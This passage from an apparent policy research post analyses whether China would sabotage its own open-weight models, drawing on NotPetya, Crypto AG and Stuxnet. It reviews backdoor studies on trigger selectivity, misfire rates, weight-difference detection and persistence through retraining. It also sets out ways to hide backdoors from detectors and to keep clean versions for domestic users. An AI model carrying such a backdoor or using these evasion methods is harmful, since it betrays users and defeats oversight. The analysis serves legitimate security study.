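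In a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, put the damage to Russia at about $245 million out of $10 billion worldwide, though the figure is a rough guess. Johansmeyer began with two Western victims, the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, which lost between 0.65% and 1% of their annual revenue. The same share of Rosneft's and Sberbank's revenue would be at least $880 million. Because both Russian companies kept their main operations running, Johansmeyer took 20% of that amount, conceding that the fraction was arbitrary, and then added an allowance for 18 smaller victims.

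Ukraine lost about $560 million, so if the estimate is even roughly right, Russia lost more than 40 cents for every dollar Ukraine lost. But Russia's economy is much larger, and even three times the estimate would be less than 0.05% of its output for the year. Johansmeyer concludes that the loss was too small to change Russia's strategic calculations.

### Whether the harm changed Russian conduct

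Sandworm's next big attack, BadRabbit, came four months after NotPetya and used much of the same code. But the group had made the encryption reversible, and the malware spread only when someone clicked on a fake software update. Maschmeyer counts about 200 targets and sees the changes as an attempt to keep control. However, the group had started work on BadRabbit around September 2016, before it released NotPetya, so the added caution may not have been entirely a reaction to that attack.

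Most of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, so if Sandworm was trying to protect Russians, it failed. Maschmeyer puts the Russian share at about 65%, and some reports cited by SecurityWeek put it above 80%. The victims included the Russian news agency Interfax and, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* from October 2018, Russia's central bank. *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* also describes the GRU as "even prepared to damage Russian companies and Russian citizens". Britain had an interest in portraying the GRU as reckless, but the list of victims supports the description. Sandworm seems to have cared much more about limiting the total damage than about sparing Russians.

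Russian attacks were more contained by 2022. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Defending Ukraine* (2022) that Russia had been "careful" that year to confine its data-destroying software to specific networks inside Ukraine, even though it attacked 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. Smith gives no reason for this, and there is little evidence that losses at home caused the change. The United States had by then imposed sanctions over NotPetya and indicted six GRU officers, which may have deterred Moscow. Moscow may also have wanted to avoid provoking NATO members during the war.

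A planner in Beijing could conclude from NotPetya that attackers can badly misjudge where their sabotage will end up, and that a state can tolerate the harm if it is small. But no Russian ministry depended on NotPetya, whereas Chinese ministries use DeepSeek and Qwen, so a backdoor in those models could harm China far more than NotPetya harmed Russia.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule can show how these costs combine. It expands the inequality given earlier, and p now stands for the chance that the sabotage works abroad. Sabotage pays when

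pG > hL + d(C + R).

G is the state's gain if the sabotage works. The chance that it misfires and does harm at home is h, and the resulting loss is L. The chance that somebody discovers the sabotage is d. If that happens, the state suffers a loss abroad, C, and a clean-up cost at home, R.

A state caught sabotaging its own models could face retaliation and lose influence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that when the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta responded with a joint statement defending open models. China would probably lose much of that support if someone found a backdoor it had planted.

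The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In every row, p is 0.5 and G is 100, so the expected gain is 50. C is also 100 in every row.

| Situation | Misfires, hL | Discovery, d(C + R) | Total cost | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No domestic reliance (d = 0.3, R = 0) | 0 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Domestic reliance (h = 0.1, L = 400, d = 0.3, R = 80) | 40 | 54 | 94 | No |
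| The same, with a perfectly selective trigger (h = 0) | 0 | 54 | 54 | No |
| The same, and harder to discover (h = 0, d = 0.2) | 0 | 36 | 36 | Yes |

In this example, a state that doesn't use the model has only foreign reactions to fear, and the 30 points of expected harm from them are less than the gain from sabotage. Heavy domestic use raises the expected harm to 94 points. A perfect trigger would remove the 40 points that come from misfires, but users at home would still have to clean up after an exposure, even if the backdoor had never fired on them. The remaining 54 points, 30 from foreign reactions and 24 from the clean-up at home, outweigh the gain only when combined.

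The main objection to the argument that domestic use restrains sabotage is that a good trigger would spare Chinese users. Such a trigger would prevent the sabotage from activating against them, but its discovery would still harm them.

The margin is small, though. With a perfect trigger, sabotage becomes worthwhile for the state once the chance of discovery, d, falls below about 28%, compared with 50% if the state had no domestic users. A trigger that fires less often also gives people fewer chances to catch it, so making the trigger more selective will probably lower d as well, and in practice the third row may turn into the fourth.

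### What the rule leaves out

The rule has no term for capture or for flawed products that return to China. Both can do harm even if h is zero and nobody announces a discovery, so the rule understates the harm sabotage could do to China. It also treats misfires and discovery as independent, but a misfire in a Chinese company could lead to discovery if the company's engineers investigated and published what they found.

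The chance of discovery also grows over time, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a better scanner in 2030 could find a backdoor planted in 2026. If the chance were 10% each year, the cumulative chance would reach 41% after five years. Some of the clean-up cost would shrink as users moved to newer models, but code the old model had written might stay in use for much longer.

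A state might also escape blame for a backdoor that is discovered. *AI Integrity* reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and that this text later ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data and created a way around the model's safeguards. If investigators found a backdoor in a Chinese model, Beijing could therefore blame an outsider. A plausible denial would reduce C but do little to reduce R, because a bank has to check its code no matter who planted the flaw.

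Finally, disabling an enemy's software for a few days might be worth far more during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime. If that raised G from 100 to 200, the expected gain would be 100, and sabotage would be worthwhile in every row of the table.

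## Giving users at home a clean version

A state could avoid most blowback by keeping a clean version for its own offices and publishing a sabotaged one under the same name. A Chinese ministry, for example, would then have no backdoor that could misfire or let an adversary in.

If Beijing could easily give Chinese users a clean version, they and foreign users would run the same weights only as long as that suited Beijing. The American and West German intelligence services once arranged something similar with cipher machines and kept it secret for decades.

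### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* recounts that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it in June 1970, each taking half. The CIA became the sole owner in June 1994 and kept the company until 2018. More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to the German broadcaster DW, and a copy of the Washington Post's investigation on MuckRock names India, Pakistan and the Vatican among the customers. The two services rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes, but friendly governments received sound versions.

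This worked partly because the company shipped each machine to a known customer, so it could decide at the factory who got which version. Customers had little chance to notice the difference, since a government that compared its cipher machines with a neighbour's would have revealed how it protected its secrets. The American owners also had few users of their own to protect, because the US government used other ciphers for its secret messages.

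Documents released in the 1970s raised suspicions about Crypto, according to the Washington Post account carried by the Daily Herald. They showed extensive correspondence between Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, and a pioneer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service. Careless public statements by officials, including President Ronald Reagan, also tipped off some of the targets.

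In March 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto salesman named Hans Bühler. The charges included spying, bribery and illegal use of alcohol, but according to Crypto Museum, the Iranians never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably picked Bühler at random, to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Bühler did not know that the machines were rigged, but his arrest still set off what the CIA's internal history calls a "storm of publicity". The company's true ownership stayed secret until journalists revealed it in 2020.

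The Soviet Union and China had distrusted the company's Western ties from the start, which protected them, although American spies learned a good deal from messages other countries sent to Moscow and Beijing. Sabotaged Chinese models might follow a similar pattern. The American defence agencies that Beijing would most like to reach are among the least likely to install Qwen, but their suppliers and foreign partners may be less careful.

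### Comparing the files

It would be much harder to hide the existence of two versions of a public model, because anyone with a copy can check whether it matches someone else's by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short string of characters computed from the entire contents of a file, and changing even one number in the weights changes it.

DeepSeek and Alibaba post their open releases on Hugging Face, an American company's site, and on ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. If one site carried a clean model and the other a sabotaged one, an engineer who compared checksums would see the difference. ModelScope could try to send different files to Chinese and foreign visitors, but this would fail as soon as one user in China shared the file, or just its checksum, with somebody abroad. Chinese companies also download models without asking any ministry, adapt them and publish the results.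 A clean version given to everybody in China would therefore soon become public.

If two users' checksums match, they have the same file, but that file could still be sabotaged. Checksums may also differ for innocent reasons. Converting the weights to a more compact format changes the checksum, and so does training the model on an office's own documents, as Chinese government bodies often do. A ministry whose copy differed from the public one would therefore not look suspicious.

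Foreigners also can't compare a copy they never see. A contractor could deliver a ministry a server with the clean model already installed. The October 2025 guidelines let provinces run models centrally for the governments below them, so Beijing might have to replace the model in only a few dozen places to protect most local offices. The claim that everyone shares the same weights is therefore much more likely to be true of Chinese companies than of the Chinese state.

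### What a clean copy would reveal

A foreign intelligence service that stole the ministry's clean copy could subtract the clean weights from the public ones and study the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the November 2026 paper on finding triggers without running the model, relies on this kind of comparison.

The method gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score for how strongly the changes in the weights react to it. In simplified form, the score of token k in one part of the model is

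z(k) = (‖ΔW x(k)‖ − μ(k)) / s(k).

ΔW is the difference between the suspect weights and the trusted ones, and x(k) is the internal representation of the token when it reaches that part of the model. Their product is large if training changed how the model handles that token. μ(k) and s(k) are the average and the spread of the same measurement across pairs of clean models. The method needs them because all retraining tends to affect the same tokens. Without this correction, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In the three designs tested both ways, the method missed every trigger without the correction and found every trigger with it. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", for example, the corrected method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

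The spies would also need about five clean retrained models to calculate the average and the spread, but they could make these from the stolen copy. Their task might be easier than the one in the paper, because if the developer had made the public version by briefly retraining the clean one, nearly all of the difference between the two would be the sabotage.

A careful developer could make the comparison much less useful. In one of the paper's tests, the attacker put the backdoor in the later layers of the model and made random changes of a normal size to the first 13 layers. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A developer could also train the two versions separately from an early stage, so they would differ throughout for ordinary reasons.

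The method is also untested on large models. The paper cites another detector that examines only a model's weights. That detector separated clean models from sabotaged ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Comparing the two copies would immediately show that they differed and might reveal a crude trigger, but it would probably not expose a well-hidden one. The spies could also run both models on millions of prompts and look for different answers, though some of the prompts would have to contain the trigger.

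A clean home version would prevent misfires in the offices that used it. But it would also be the best available tool for finding the backdoor, and each office that received it would be another place from which somebody could steal it. This gives the state a reason to protect as few users as possible.

### Quieter ways to protect some users

Beijing could reserve clean copies for the military command, the security services and the offices of the central leadership, which could run them on closed networks so that foreigners would not see which version they had. City governments, hospitals, banks, power companies and private firms would still be exposed. The protected agencies would not be completely safe either, because they buy software from contractors whose programmers may use the public model to write it.

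There is no public evidence of such special copies. Even the PLA laboratory that asked for Nvidia chips in 2025 named models that anyone could download. To protect such units, Beijing would have to give them a different file without explaining what was wrong with the public version.

Instead of supplying a separate copy, the state could have its offices retrain the public model before using it. Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed, but a state that had planted the backdoor would have the big advantage of knowing the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a small edit built from the trigger word removed backdoors after every other method tried had failed. For example, resetting all the weights that the detection method had scanned left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

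The state could put such an edit into the software that offices use to adapt models. But a county hospital that installed the public version directly would miss it, and so would most private companies. Anyone who compared an edited copy with the public one might also be able to work out the trigger.

Hosted services would need no second download. Alibaba could run a clean Qwen on its own cloud and publish a sabotaged one. Cloud customers never receive the weights, so they could not compare checksums with the published version. They could send the same questions to both versions, but a dormant backdoor might leave the answers almost identical. Most Chinese companies that use large models do so through a public cloud, so keeping the cloud version clean would protect much of the economy.

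Differences between the hosted and published models would not seem strange, because companies already have commercial reasons for them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, but resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a hosted model.

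Hosting, though, doesn't protect the users a security planner would worry about most. Government, financial and military users with secrets to keep want to run models offline, so they would have the sabotaged file on their servers. The state could give them clean copies and leave companies to use the cloud. That would still leave exposed the city governments with their own servers, hospitals, universities, manufacturers and start-ups that adapt the public weights. Sabotage could seriously harm them, but Beijing would protect other users first.

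### Plans to keep some models in China

China's most important users may stop using the same weights as foreigners even if nobody plans any sabotage. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out one version of the tiered system at the Supreme People's Court's roundtable in May 2026. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen wanted developers to file a notice with regulators even for basic technology, and wanted both a security review and export controls for frontier technology. In August, Cheung and Wang still described tiered governance as something legal scholars and party media were discussing.

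By then the government was discussing limits of its own. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about restricting foreign access to top models, including some that the companies had not yet released. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at these meetings also suggested treating the leaking or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

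The talks had produced no decision by the summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. In August, Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

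On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so it does not affect Qwen and DeepSeek weights already downloaded. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Companies must already register before they export anything listed in the draft.

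The draft is more favourable to open weights than Chen's proposal. The ministry's spokesperson promised nearly automatic licences for companies that open-source AI technology, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Within a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gained the right to open-source their models and license them abroad, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that Stan (2026) quotes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

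According to the same account, China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", and of agents built mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government affairs. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data". The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the ten most capable in the world. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) calls this approach "tiered management", so the government has adopted the idea of tiers, but not Chen's version.

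Foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A state that wanted to sabotage a hosted model would hardly need a trigger, because the company running it could give different versions to different customers. Foreigners would then lose any protection they got from using the same weights as people in that state.

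The proposed bans would make some official systems legally unavailable abroad, but their users might still depend on public weights. If a defence contractor built an agent on Qwen, China would forbid the agent's export, but the agent could still run on the same Qwen weights that foreigners download. Only users whose underlying model is unpublished would be safe from sabotage of the public one.

### How much would remain at stake

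If China's ministries, army and banks moved to unpublished models, they would have much less to lose from sabotage of the public ones. The invented figures in the earlier decision table illustrate how this could change the outcome. In the row with domestic reliance and an imperfect trigger, sabotage has an expected gain of 50 and a loss of 94, of which 64 is harm at home. If users who account for about 70% of the harm at home switched to other models, that harm would fall to about 19 and the total loss to about 49, so sabotage would just become worthwhile.

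A few users, such as the army and the power companies, could account for most of that 70%, so the state's stake could fall sharply even while the number of Chinese users kept growing.

But such a move would probably take years. Offices would keep some older models and the code those models wrote. Until the important users had moved, a backdoor in the public weights would still endanger them, and a planner would have to consider where today's weights might still be running in several years.

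Beijing could also weaken its restraint without intending to. AsiaOne reports that, according to the Commerce Ministry, the controls are partly meant to keep dangerous tools, such as AI that writes malicious software, out of the wrong hands. Keeping powerful models in China for that reason would reduce the state's stake in the public ones as much as keeping them there to prepare for sabotage. Foreign analysts may be able to see this shift in Chinese procurement notices if military units that now ask for DeepSeek and Qwen begin to ask for models that nobody outside China can download.

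## Triggers that respond only to foreign targets

The main objection to the argument that a state's own use of its models restrains it from sabotaging them is that a backdoor might activate only for foreigners. Chinese hospitals, banks and city governments are among the hardest users to supply with a clean copy, because many can download the public model themselves. To spare them, Beijing would need a backdoor that stayed dormant for Chinese users. If it could build one, the whole country could run the sabotaged weights with little danger of setting off the backdoor.

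A model can't check a user's nationality, so the trigger has to be something in its input, which is text and sometimes sound or images, that tends to go with being foreign, such as English prose or the name of an American company. The trigger's selectivity depends on how closely that feature matches the people the state wants to target.

### Two kinds of error

A selective trigger is meant to separate targets from everyone else, but it can misfire on a domestic user or stay dormant when a real target is using the model. Loosening the trigger's condition catches more targets but also causes more misfires.

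Misfires have two causes. The model may have learned the trigger inexactly and activate when the condition is absent. Or the condition may really be present in a Chinese user's input. Better training can reduce the first kind of misfire but not the second. If the trigger were English text, a model that recognised English perfectly would still fire on every English prompt typed in Shenzhen. If the backdoor always activates when its condition is met, the misfire rate per domestic request is

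m = c + (1 − c) × e.

Here c is the share of domestic requests that meet the condition, and e is the chance that the model activates when a request does not meet it.

The earlier misfire example assumed 100 million requests a day to one model. If the whole country sends a billion a day, a misfire rate of one in a million causes 1,000 misfires daily, and a rate of one in a billion causes one. The billion is illustrative but probably close. According to a Frost & Sullivan survey, Chinese companies used more than 10 trillion tokens a day on large models in the first half of 2025, and Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for 28% of that. If the average request took 3,000 tokens, those two model families would have received about 930 million requests a day. Many of those requests went to hosted models instead of the published weights, but usage has also grown quickly since.

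A planner would find it hard to confirm such low rates before release. As a rule of thumb, if a test of n prompts produces no misfires, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million prompts without a misfire, which a large laboratory could manage. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion, equal to three days of the whole country's assumed use. The test prompts would also have to resemble what Chinese users type.

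### The precedent of Stuxnet

The best precedent for a selective payload is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and was discovered in 2010. By September of that year, the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The worm also reached American computers. The oil company Chevron found it on its network but reported no damage.

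Stuxnet did not harm Chevron because its payload activated only on certain Siemens controllers connected to a large set of motor drives, from specific manufacturers, that ran at the high speeds centrifuges need. On computers without that equipment, the worm kept spreading but sabotaged nothing. Stuxnet's makers expected it to reach machines they weren't targeting, so they built in this check. NotPetya's makers relied on Ukrainian accounting software to select their victims, and once the malware spread further, it destroyed data on whatever computers it infected.

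This precision required a lot of intelligence work, because the attackers had to know the layout of the Iranian plant in detail. It also didn't keep the operation secret. The worm spread widely, which helped researchers find it, and they then published how it worked. In the terms of the earlier decision rule, Stuxnet had a very low chance of doing harm at home but a substantial chance of discovery.

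### Why a language model is less exact

Stuxnet's programmers wrote its test as explicit instructions, so a near match failed the test. A developer can't write such instructions into a model's weights, because the model learns its trigger from examples and may also respond to inputs that resemble them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls language model backdoors "fuzzy" for this reason and contrasts them with software backdoors.

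For example, the developers of Gaperon, a French model, planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A secret phrase of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the phrase in all six word orders on the version with 8 billion parameters. The correct order worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the wrong orders worked about 96% of the time and the fully reversed phrase worked 69.8% of the time, although a password check would have rejected all five. Spelling mattered more than word order, since mixing up the fragments within and between the words destroyed the effect.

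In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined three sizes of the same model. They identified the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for handling ordinary French or German text. Three to six heads were on both lists, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger therefore works partly through the same components as normal language, which makes some accidental activation plausible. The study did not measure accidental activation, and it leaves open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

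In other experiments, models responded more precisely to their triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the source of the figure of 250 poisoned documents, Souly, Rando and colleagues taught a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Similar triggers mostly failed to cause the switch. A Llama model they had taught to comply with harmful requests was similarly precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose own models often reacted to fragments of a trigger, add that an attacker could use further training to suppress responses to inexact triggers.

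A determined developer could therefore probably make a model much stricter than Gaperon about responding only to a fixed phrase. But foreign users don't identify themselves with one, and the more natural signs that a user is foreign are harder for a model to learn.

### Language

The most obvious sign of a foreign target is the language of the prompt. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several open models, including a Qwen and a DeepSeek model with about 7 billion parameters each, to misbehave when asked a question in German, French or Italian. The models either insulted speakers of that language or gave a wrong answer.

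The backdoor usually worked more than 90% of the time on the kinds of question used in training. For chat models trained on general conversation and tested on six other tasks, the average success rate fell to 37.6%. A more elaborate training method improved on this by up to 37%, but on one Llama model it lowered the average success rate for Italian from 29% to 23%. A state that used this kind of trigger would miss many of its targets.

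In most settings the models never misbehaved on clean prompts, and in nearly all the others they did so less than 2% of the time. The one exception was the DeepSeek model with a German trigger, which misfired on 40.5% of clean prompts in a test of common-sense questions but only 0.2% in a similar test. A planner who had run only the second test would have concluded that the backdoor rarely misfired.

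Even a test result of zero misfires is weak evidence for a model used across a whole country. The common-sense test has only about 1,140 questions, so a model that never misfired on it could still misfire on one request in 380. At a billion requests a day, that would be 2.6 million misfires daily.

Chinese and English use different scripts, so a model might separate them more cleanly than it separates English and German. The bigger problem is that Chinese people use English at work. Programming keywords are in English, as are most library names and error messages. Chinese scientists write papers in English, exporters negotiate contracts in it, and the overseas subsidiaries of state companies often run on it. If the model mistook only one in 100 domestic requests for English ones, the trigger would misfire 10 million times a day.

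A trigger in a less common language would misfire less often but reach fewer people. A German trigger would seldom fire in Chinese offices, though it might fire in the German factory of the Chinese battery maker CATL. It would also miss German engineers whenever they worked in English. People in Taiwan, an especially important target for Beijing, write Chinese in traditional characters. This would distinguish them from users in mainland China but not from those in Hong Kong and Macau, so a trigger aimed at Taipei's banks would also hit Hong Kong's.

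### Organisations and American software

The state could tie the backdoor to the name of a company or agency instead. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which the trigger was "Google", planted using examples in one language and tested in six. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a trigger planted in English worked on 94.6% of English prompts, 68.2% of Portuguese ones and 57.2% of German ones. In Aya, another model of that size, it worked on 54% of English prompts and hardly ever in the other languages. Chinese was not among the six, but the Llama result suggests that a name learned from English text might also activate the backdoor in Chinese text.

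Even if the model always recognised the name, people who mention an organisation often don't belong to it. Google puts copyright notices with its name in much of the open-source code it publishes, and Chinese phone makers build on that code. One PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents. If that system translated American military reports, its input might often contain the names of American defence contractors. The contractors' own engineers would have little reason to tell a model who employs them. Such a trigger could therefore misfire on the users Beijing most wants to protect.

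An internal project name would be a better trigger, because few outsiders would type it. But the state would have to learn the name before it trained the model, and the target would have to keep using it.

*AI Integrity*, a report by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a trigger that doesn't rely on names. In its fictional scenario for 2028, a compromised coding model inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software. These signs might be typically American ways of commenting code, or naming styles that only federal contractors use. The bugs are subtle, and rare enough to fit within the normal error rate of AI-written code.

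*AI Integrity* concedes in a footnote that such a backdoor might be too "trigger-happy", and so easy for the developer to detect in its own tests. In the paper's scenario, Chinese operatives have secretly poisoned an American company's model, so they have to get past that company's testers. A Chinese developer that sabotaged its own model under orders would have less trouble with its testers but more with its users. Much of the fictional model's user base is presumably American, so a loose trigger would often hit an intended target. In Qwen, the same trigger could also hit many Chinese users, because the model has an enormous Chinese user base and many Chinese programmers use the same open-source libraries and conventions as Americans.

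According to KrASIA, Jason Corso said that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably, but *AI Integrity* calls backdoors that respond to trigger phrases "already technically feasible". The experiments support *AI Integrity* on fixed phrases, which models of many sizes have learned well. They support Corso more on broader conditions, since the language triggers often failed on unfamiliar tasks and in one case misfired badly. "American software" is a vaguer category than "German", because there is no clear boundary between an American project and a Chinese one built on American libraries.

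Broad context can still affect the code a model writes, as CrowdStrike found when it gave DeepSeek-R1 prompts on subjects sensitive to Beijing. But slightly shifting the average quality of that code is much easier than building a backdoor that reliably activates for one country's programmers and almost never for another's.

### A person's voice

With speech models, the trigger can be one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Imperial College London, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues trained models to write "I am hacked" instead of a transcript whenever the speaker was the actress Judi Dench. The researchers needed only two minutes of real recordings, which they supplemented with 18 minutes of cloned speech. The victim's own voice activates the backdoor, so nobody has to add a signal to the victim's input.

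They tested the models on 190 new clips of Dench and 80 clips of other speakers. They also used FLEURS, a separate collection of clean recordings, to look for misfires.

| Model | Activated by Dench | Activated by other speakers | Activated on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium (OpenAI) | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% |
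| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% |

The two Qwen models were far less selective than the others. Whisper and Parakeet only transcribe, whereas the Qwen models are general language models that accept sound. Krčo and colleagues suspect that the accompanying text prompt weakens the backdoor and that the extra training overwrites some of what the models had learned. If they are right, it may be hardest to plant a precise trigger of this type in general-purpose models, the kind Chinese offices use most.

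Voices similar to the target's caused more misfires. When the target was the actress Naomi Watts, Whisper-medium misfired on 10.9% of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her. The larger version of Whisper recognised Dench more reliably than Whisper-medium did, at 99.5%, but it also misfired more often on the voices closest to hers, at 7.2% compared with 2.8%.

All 22 of the larger model's misfires on people with Dench's accent came from two speakers. Misfires of text triggers might be similarly concentrated. An average rate of one in a million could mean that one Chinese translation office, whose work happens to resemble the trigger, gets bad output every week. Its staff would be much more likely to notice a pattern than a million scattered users who each saw one odd answer.

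Ordinary Chinese offices would seldom process recordings of a foreign official's voice, but state broadcasters would when they transcribe foreign speeches, and so would intelligence officers when they transcribe intercepted calls. Poor sound might partly protect the intelligence officers, because the backdoor responded to only 53% of Dench's clips on telephone-quality audio.

### What further training does to a trigger

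A trigger may not stay selective after release, because users retrain the model. Krčo and colleagues took backdoored models aimed at two other actors, Watts and Dev Patel, and trained them further on clean speech. In Whisper-medium the backdoor practically disappeared, and at most 2.3% of the targets' clips still activated it. The backdoor in the smaller Qwen model was much more persistent. Its average success rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5% after training on a collection of unrelated speech. Training on recordings that included the target removed the backdoor completely, but a user who doesn't know who the target is can't choose such recordings on purpose.

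The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors in text models survive further training. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, and Lai and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning could make a backdoor activate far more often.

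A foreign company that retrains Qwen might unknowingly erase the backdoor, and the state would lose a target. Retraining by a Chinese police force might also erase the backdoor, or it might loosen the trigger so that other voices set it off. Krčo and colleagues measured how often the targets' voices still triggered the backdoor after retraining, but not how often other voices did, so their experiment can't show whether erasing or loosening is more likely.

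### Dates, secret phrases and combinations

A backdoor triggered by a date would activate for users in Beijing and Washington within hours of each other. A state planning a war could choose the date and move its own users to clean models beforehand. But it would have to fix the date when it trained the model, perhaps years in advance, and a sudden nationwide switch would look suspicious. The trigger also works only if the date appears in the model's input, so the backdoor could misfire early if a user asked about a document that mentioned it.

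A secret phrase offers the best separation. A long random string would almost never turn up by chance in Chinese use, so c would be practically zero and nearly all misfires would come from the model learning the phrase inexactly. But somebody has to deliver the phrase to the target. *AI Integrity* assumes that Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies who could hide it in files. An insider who can add text to a company's code could sometimes plant a security hole directly, without a sabotaged model. The phrase may still be worth using, because it is less conspicuous than a hole and can corrupt everything the model later writes for that project.

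Trigger phrases can also spread to Chinese users. If the insider hides one in an open-source project, Chinese developers will download it along with everyone else. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so a phrase deep in a copied file might still work. Anyone who discovers an ordinary secret phrase can also use it against Chinese users, but a keyed backdoor would avoid this weakness.

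The state could also make the backdoor activate only when several signs appear together. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, notes that this sharply reduces accidental activations. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured the effect using ordinary words from fields such as medicine and video streaming. On 5,000 normal queries, a one-word trigger activated falsely about 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a trigger of four or five words.

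That is a tenfold improvement, but at a billion requests a day it would still leave a million false activations daily. The improvement is also much smaller than multiplying the probabilities would suggest. If five words each had an independent 1% chance of causing a false activation, and the backdoor needed all five, the combined rate would be one in ten billion. The actual rate can be higher because real conditions tend to occur together and a model may accept a partial match.

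*AI Integrity* proposes a trigger that fires only when code looks American and also contains something like a specific company's name. Most Chinese users would never meet both conditions, but a Chinese supplier to Apple might meet them every day. It would write in English, follow Apple's coding style and mention Apple by name. The second condition does little to protect such a firm, because its ties to the target make both conditions likely. The remaining misfires would therefore fall disproportionately on exporters and overseas subsidiaries, which matter a lot to the Chinese economy.

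### Precision against reach

The next table uses invented numbers for a model that receives a billion domestic requests and 100 million requests from foreign targets each day, and that recognises every condition perfectly (e = 0).

| Trigger | Share of target requests that meet it | Share of domestic requests that meet it | Targets' requests hit per day | Misfires per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 90% | 5% | 90 million | 50 million |
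| Signs of an American software project | 40% | 0.1% | 40 million | 1 million |
| Name of one contractor | 1% | 1 in a million | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Secret phrase planted by an insider | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 | 1 |

The broad triggers in the first two rows could damage a whole economy, but they would also damage China's. They would misfire on Chinese users who write in English or work on American-style software, and better training would not prevent this because these users match the trigger. The narrow triggers in the last two rows would affect almost no one in China, as long as the model recognised them exactly.

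Errors in recognizing the trigger would change the rows for narrow triggers most. If the model also activated on one in a million requests that did not meet the condition, the secret phrase would cause about 1,000 misfires a day instead of one. At Zhang and Pei's rate of 0.1%, every row would gain about a million misfires a day. A state laboratory could probably achieve a much lower error rate than academic researchers, who had smaller models and less reason to pursue one. But its rate would have to be thousands of times lower than Zhang and Pei's for the narrow triggers to be as safe as the table suggests.

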